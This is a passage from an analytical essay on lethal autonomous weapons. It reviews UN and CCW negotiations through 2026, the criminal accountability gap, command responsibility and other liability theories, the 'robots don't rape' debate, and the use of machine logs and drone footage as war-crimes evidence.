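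Campaigners had mixed feelings about the report. In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch judged that the report understated the group's progress but gave states enough to start negotiating. In Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026), the director of Stop Killer Robots accused the United States, Russia and their allies of trying to weaken the text. Lex International, a Geneva group that funds work on the issue, named India and Israel alongside them as key opponents of negotiations.

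The decision fell to the CCW's review conference in Geneva in November 2026. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, asked delegates to move towards a binding instrument with "clear prohibitions and restrictions", as Deen (2026) reports in *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed opening negotiations. At the conference's mid-point, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of a binding instrument, in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. But the CCW decides by consensus, so any of its 128 members can block a proposal, and the United States was among those opposed to this one.

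Early on 21 November, the conference agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 without committing itself to binding rules, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador chaired the meeting, described the result as a mandate to begin drafting an instrument and a significant step forward. *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) quotes that statement alongside Stop Killer Robots' view that the outcome was the lowest common denominator. The two descriptions are compatible, since states now have a drafting task and a date, which they lacked before, but the accord could still consist of voluntary guidelines.

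The UN General Assembly votes by majority, so opponents cannot block its resolutions. Its first resolution on autonomous weapons passed in 2023 with 152 votes, and in 2026 Stop Killer Robots reported wider backing in *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. Such resolutions show what most governments want but are not binding. States that lose patience with the CCW could negotiate a treaty elsewhere, as they did for anti-personnel mines in 1997. The United States, Russia and China never joined that treaty, and they might well stay out of one on autonomous weapons too.

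### Whose predictions have held up

Events have mostly supported Waxman and Anderson's view of the politics. They expected some states to stay out of any ban, and states that are developing autonomous weapons have so far refused even to promise binding rules. The one substantial agreement, on how to describe the weapons, came out of years of expert discussion, much as Waxman and Anderson had recommended.

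Anderson and colleagues' own programme has not fared well either. In 2014 they saw a "probably short-lived" opportunity to write rules before armed forces fielded autonomous weapons in large numbers. Twelve years later there is still no international instrument, binding or otherwise. They had warned that early treaty negotiations would harden states' positions, but positions hardened without any such negotiations.

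That delay supports the campaigners' warning that the weapons would arrive before the rules. The extent of their use is less certain. Deen describes growing deployment in Ukraine, the Middle East and Africa, while activists cited by ABC News say that drones able to strike independently have appeared only in select instances. Votes in Geneva and New York are no evidence for or against the forecast in *Losing Humanity* that no machine will ever be able to comply with the law of armed conflict.

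## Who answers for crimes committed with autonomous weapons

Courts punish people, so after an autonomous weapon system kills civilians, a prosecutor has to connect a person with the attack. This is fairly easy if a commander launched the weapon to kill civilians. Buchan and Tsagourias explain in *Autonomous Cyber Weapons and Command Responsibility* (2020) that she has then committed a war crime herself. She is also guilty if she knew that civilians would die in the ordinary course of events, and anyone who knowingly helped her is an accomplice.

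A commander is much harder to prosecute if she sent an autonomous weapon to attack enemy vehicles on a busy road and it destroyed a bus. She did not want the passengers to die and did not know that they would. She may have known that the weapon sometimes makes such mistakes and accepted the risk, which many national legal systems treat as recklessness. But Article 30 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that founded the International Criminal Court, requires intent and knowledge. Zamani, in *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025), reports that the court read this requirement strictly in the Katanga case, so accepting a foreseeable risk is not enough for a conviction. Saxon, in *Autonomous Weapon Systems, Human Dignity and International Law* (2016), warns that a guilty mind may become impossible to prove once weapons act too fast for people to supervise them. Lawyers call the resulting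 lack of criminal responsibility an accountability gap.

### Command responsibility

McDonald's *Autonomous Agents and Command Responsibility*, chapter 12 of the *Routledge Handbook of War, Law and Technology*, concerns command responsibility, a doctrine that might close part of this gap. There is no known public summary of the chapter's argument, or of chapters 24 and 25, on future war crimes and digital evidence. The doctrine itself is well documented, and its modern form dates to 1945, when a tribunal convicted the Japanese general Tomoyuki Yamashita for failing to prevent his troops' atrocities.

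Article 28 of the Rome Statute now sets three main conditions: the accused was the superior of whoever committed the crime, knew or should have known of it, and failed to take reasonable measures to prevent or punish it. The "should have known" standard makes the doctrine attractive for autonomous weapons because it covers careless commanders who would escape liability under Article 30.

Buchan and Tsagourias argue that an autonomous weapon can meet the first condition. A soldier makes his own decisions but still counts as a subordinate, because he acts within a system that trains, directs, monitors and corrects him. An autonomous weapon also acts within such a system, and its commander controls it by technical means instead of orders and discipline. They write about cyber weapons, and one of their examples shows how limited this control can be. Stuxnet, a computer worm that wrecked centrifuges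 at Iran's Natanz nuclear plant, could not communicate with its operators after its release, because Natanz had no connection to the wider internet. The operators had to exercise any control they had before they released it.

Alessandra Spadaro's *A Weapon is No Subordinate* rejects this approach because the doctrine presupposes a relationship between people, and the control it requires differs from a person's control over a weapon. Spadaro's position is more convincing, partly because the doctrine also requires a crime by the subordinate. Crimes require a guilty mind, which a machine does not have, so the attack on the bus may not count as a crime that the commander failed to prevent. Judges would have to stretch both requirements to convict the commander. Saxon, who wants broad accountability, cautions that fairness to the accused limits how far criminal law can go.

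Command responsibility applies as usual when a soldier uses an autonomous weapon to murder civilians and his commander ignores it. It does not help hold anyone responsible if the soldier who launched the weapon also acted in good faith.

The second condition depends on what a commander could have found out. Zamani doubts that "should have known" still makes sense when commanders lack the expertise to anticipate a system's behaviour and even its developers cannot always explain it. Jenks and Roff (2022), in *AI Enabled Weapons*, likewise expect that the theory of command responsibility will have to change, since it makes commanders liable for violations they could foresee. But a commander can know that a system mistakes buses for army lorries in fog without understanding its neural network, if the test report records the fault. Jonathan Kwik, whose work Zamani describes, recommends rigorous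 technical training for commanders, which would also help prosecutors because a trained commander could hardly plead ignorance of a documented fault. The standard fails only for faults that no reasonable test would have revealed.

As for the third condition, a commander can prevent further harm by grounding the weapon or having engineers correct it. She cannot meaningfully punish it, but the Rome Statute also lets her meet her duty by referring the matter to the competent authorities, who can look for a human culprit.

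### Miller's definition of human control

In *Command Responsibility* (2021), Miller, a US Army lawyer, uses the doctrine to define meaningful human control as the control a commander needs in order to command responsibly. A commander does not approve every shot her soldiers fire, so she need not approve every shot by a machine. But the weapon's design must let her understand its abilities and limits and explain them to her troops. She must also be able to restrict at least where and when it operates, and to investigate why it did something unexpected.

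Miller imagines a weapon that hunts tanks and mistakes civilian objects for tanks slightly more often than a person would. The commander could use it only on stretches of road far from towns, when traffic is light, and have soldiers keep civilians off the road. That would free her helicopters to support infantry in the towns, where human pilots are better at telling fighters from civilians. To use the weapon nearer the towns, she might need to program no-fire areas around hospitals or assign a human supervisor. If enemy jamming could cut off the supervisor, she would have to decide beforehand whether the weapon should keep attacking or stop.

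After an unlawful strike, investigators would compare the commander's precautions with what she knew or should have known. If her superiors gave her an inaccurate assessment of the weapon's reliability, they might be liable instead. Miller accepts that nobody is guilty if a well-tested weapon, used with all reasonable care, does something unforeseeable. He compares this to a satellite-guided bomb that strays because of an unexpected error. In his view, such a failure is unforeseeable only the first time, because the commander has then been warned. She may be criminally liable if she keeps using the weapon without an investigation.

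"Only the first time" is too optimistic. An army that fields thousands of copies of a weapon may see the same fault in dozens of places in one night, before anyone has investigated. A complex system can also fail in many ways. If it attacks a farm lorry in May and a school bus in June, a court would have to decide whether the second attack repeated a known failure, and the defence would argue that it was a new one.

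To settle that question, investigators would have to find out why the software acted as it did. Miller therefore thinks lawful use will probably require "understandable AI", which lets people review the basis for a system's actions. Without it, commanders might have to restrict the weapon severely or give it up. He also assumes that command responsibility covers harm done by weapons, which Spadaro disputes. His design requirements would be useful even if she is right, since engineers could build to them and courts could use them as a standard of care.

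### Other ways to hold someone responsible

Several scholars whom Zamani surveys would avoid the problem of treating the machine as a subordinate. Paola Gaeta would adapt indirect perpetration, the rule for someone who commits a crime through another person. If a doctor secretly fills a syringe with poison and an unsuspecting nurse injects it, the doctor is the murderer. IEET's *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap* discusses a similar proposal under the name "innocent agency". In Gaeta's version, the weapon takes the nurse's place, and the commander is guilty if she had enough control over the circumstances and foresaw the likely outcome. Nobody needs to attribute a guilty mind to the machine. But a commander who did not foresee the attack on the bus would not be guilty under this rule.

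Marta Bo would go further and base liability on negligent supervision or reckless reliance on opaque systems. This would cover commanders who accepted a known risk, but the International Criminal Court could not easily adopt it without changing its statute. Gabriel Hallevy suggests treating some AI systems as capable of criminal liability, much like corporations. The comparison is weak because a weapon, unlike a company, has no money to lose and no managers who want to keep it.

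Suppliers might also be held responsible. Chatham House's *Securing justice for cyber-enabled international crimes* (2026) examines whether companies that provide cyber infrastructure are complicit when others use it for international crimes. A similar question would arise if a firm kept updating a weapon's software after learning that its customer uses the weapon against civilians. The firm's knowledge would be easier to show than that of a programmer who left the project years before the war.

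Better records of what commanders authorised could help under any of these theories. Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, considers "advance control directives", a kind of contract in which a commander authorises actions for a future situation, including one that will unfold faster than people can react. A directive might permit attacks on tanks within a marked area until noon and forbid them within 500 metres of a village. If the weapon then struck inside the village, investigators would know that the commander had forbidden it and could examine the software. Zamani points out that a system may misread a directive in unpredictable surroundings, so the directive proves what the commander wanted but doesn't ensure that the weapon will do it.

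Some writers doubt that the accountability gap is as wide as critics suppose. Nathan Wood, of Hamburg University of Technology, argues that limits set beforehand can preserve clear lines of responsibility even when nobody supervises the weapon in real time. The political philosopher Alex Leveringhaus finds that some of the main ethical objections to autonomous weapons, including the accountability gap, may also apply to older ones, and he sees the unpredictability of autonomous weapons as the real problem. *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (2026) treats AI as the latest step in a long process, from artillery to precision missiles, that has distanced people who use force from those who suffer it. In this view, AI speeds up the process but does not fundamentally change the moral structure that governs it.

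These arguments are persuasive about moral responsibility, but a criminal conviction requires more. People can reasonably blame a general for fielding an unreliable weapon even when no prosecutor could prove the mental element of a war crime. Saxon therefore wants the rules of state responsibility to supplement criminal trials. Under those rules, a state can owe reparations for its forces' unlawful acts, and the victims' side does not have to identify a guilty individual. Compensation from a state would not satisfy people who believe someone should go to prison, but it could cover cases where no one can be convicted.

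### The "robots don't rape" dispute

The difficulty of convicting anyone would matter less if using autonomous weapons led to fewer crimes than using soldiers. Supporters of these weapons have made this argument about rape in particular. Heyns, the UN special rapporteur, acknowledged the argument in his work for the Human Rights Council. Several experts then repeated it at the first CCW meeting on the subject, in Geneva in May 2014.

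Homayounnejad and Overill say that engineers could program robots to rape. This matters only if leaders would use such machines. In the abstract of chapter 14, they cite the mass rapes in Bosnia as evidence that some leaders believe the end justifies such means. They think this is especially likely when leaders see a conflict between unequal sides as inevitable.

The abstract opens with a robot that Briggs and Scheutz built to reject instructions. The robot checks "felicity conditions", a term from the philosophy of language for the conditions that make an instruction appropriate. The abstract does not explain the experiment's purpose. A supporter of autonomous weapons could cite it as evidence that a robot can refuse an unlawful order. The experiment fits the abstract's argument better as a warning, because a government planning atrocities could leave those conditions out.

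Sandvik and Lohne (2015) had already criticised the claim in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons*. They compare its use in selling weapons to the way governments cite online child pornography to justify widespread censorship and surveillance. They also object that the claim assumes military technology will always work as intended. The comparison may explain why people make the claim, but the claim could be true even if their motives are bad.

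Their second article, *What's Wrong with the Idea that 'Robots don't Rape'?* (2015), makes the better objection that a robot, unlike a soldier, cannot refuse an order to rape. They add that the legal definition of rape covers penetration with any object and is not limited to acts by men against women, so a machine could carry out the physical act. This would be one of the easier cases legally, since whoever ordered or programmed the attack would have intended it.

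Sandvik and Lohne also draw on the political scientist Charli Carpenter, who argued in 2014 that people who make the claim treat wartime rape as a breach of discipline, when armed forces often use it strategically. Data from Dara Cohen, a political scientist at Harvard, support part of this view. Of 86 major civil wars between 1980 and 2009, 67 had reports of rape by state forces, and in 85 per cent of those 67, the reports included rape in detention.

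The figures show that rape is not mainly a problem of undisciplined rebels. They do not show how often governments ordered it, because soldiers who disobeyed their officers also count as state perpetrators. They also do not measure scale, since a war with a few reports counts the same as one with thousands. They do not cover machines, but the finding on detention still matters for the claim, because a drone that hunts tanks does not replace prison guards and so would not prevent rape in prisons.

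The claim is defensible for governments that want to obey the law but cannot fully control their troops. If such a government sends machines into a village instead of infantry, no soldiers are present to rape anyone, and the munitions armies use now could not do so. A government that wanted a machine capable of rape would have to commission one, leaving designs, contracts and code for a prosecutor to find. Leaders can encourage soldiers to rape while leaving far less evidence.

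Autonomous weapons do not rape, but this is a weak argument for autonomy, because remotely piloted drones do not rape either. The benefit comes from keeping soldiers away from civilians. An army that occupies a village will still need people to search houses and guard prisoners, at least until robots can do that work.

### What a machine's records could prove

Any prosecution would depend on evidence, the subject of chapter 25 by Homayounnejad, Overill and Gow. An autonomous weapon might record far more than a soldier remembers. Suppose its log shows that the software labelled the bus an army lorry with 55 per cent confidence, that an officer had lowered the required confidence from 90 to 50 per cent that morning, and that she had dismissed a warning about civilian traffic. The label would help explain the attack, and the other two entries would be evidence of what the officer knew.

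In *Battlefield Evidence in the Age of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Warfare*, Wells (2025) finds that military data can help prove the act, the perpetrator's state of mind and the link to senior leaders who never visited the scene. That link is commonly the hardest part of a case for prosecutors.

Drone footage has already been useful. In June 2022 a Ukrainian reconnaissance drone filmed Russian forces firing on a civilian couple's car near Izium and throwing the injured husband into a ditch. The Ukrainian military gave the footage to the police, who interviewed the victims and examined the site after Ukraine recaptured the area. In Mali, also in 2022, a French drone filmed fighters from the Russian Wagner Group burying bodies near a former French base. The fighters then presented the site as the scene of a French massacre. The footage exposed the deception and may be evidence of a war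 crime against the dead.

Evidence of this kind is easy to lose. A loitering munition destroys any log it carries when it explodes, so the data survive only if the munition has already transmitted them, and jamming can block the transmission. Soldiers who recover wreckage may have only five to ten minutes at the scene, according to Wells, and often fail to record exactly where they found an item or who handled it. A defence lawyer can use these gaps to argue that someone tampered with the evidence.

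False data are harder to detect than missing data. An enemy can feed a system fake signals or corrupt its training data without necessarily alerting its operators. Even if digital signatures showed that nobody had changed a log after the attack, the log could still be an accurate record of a fake signal.

Courts may also struggle to understand the evidence they receive. Wells cites a scenario by Chris Jenks and Eric Talbot Jensen in which one AI system directs a drone and decides when it films, then sharpens the images and applies facial recognition. Makayla Beitler and Jensen suggest calling a separate expert for each part of the process, an approach no court has yet tried. Judges might reject such evidence because it is unfamiliar, or trust it too much because a computer produced it. Keeping the original images would at least let the defence check what the software added.

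Secrecy may be the greatest obstacle. Armed forces classify almost everything they collect and usually have no legal duty to give it to prosecutors. Wells expects AI to make them more reluctant to share it, because nobody can be sure which piece of data might help an enemy's system. A cyber attack on the International Criminal Court in September 2023 gave them another reason for caution. NATO has policies for sharing biometric data with law enforcement but none for drone footage.

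In the Izium and Mali cases, the forces that held the footage wanted to expose an enemy. After an unlawful attack by an autonomous weapon, the suspect's own armed forces would usually hold the most important records and would have much less reason to release them.
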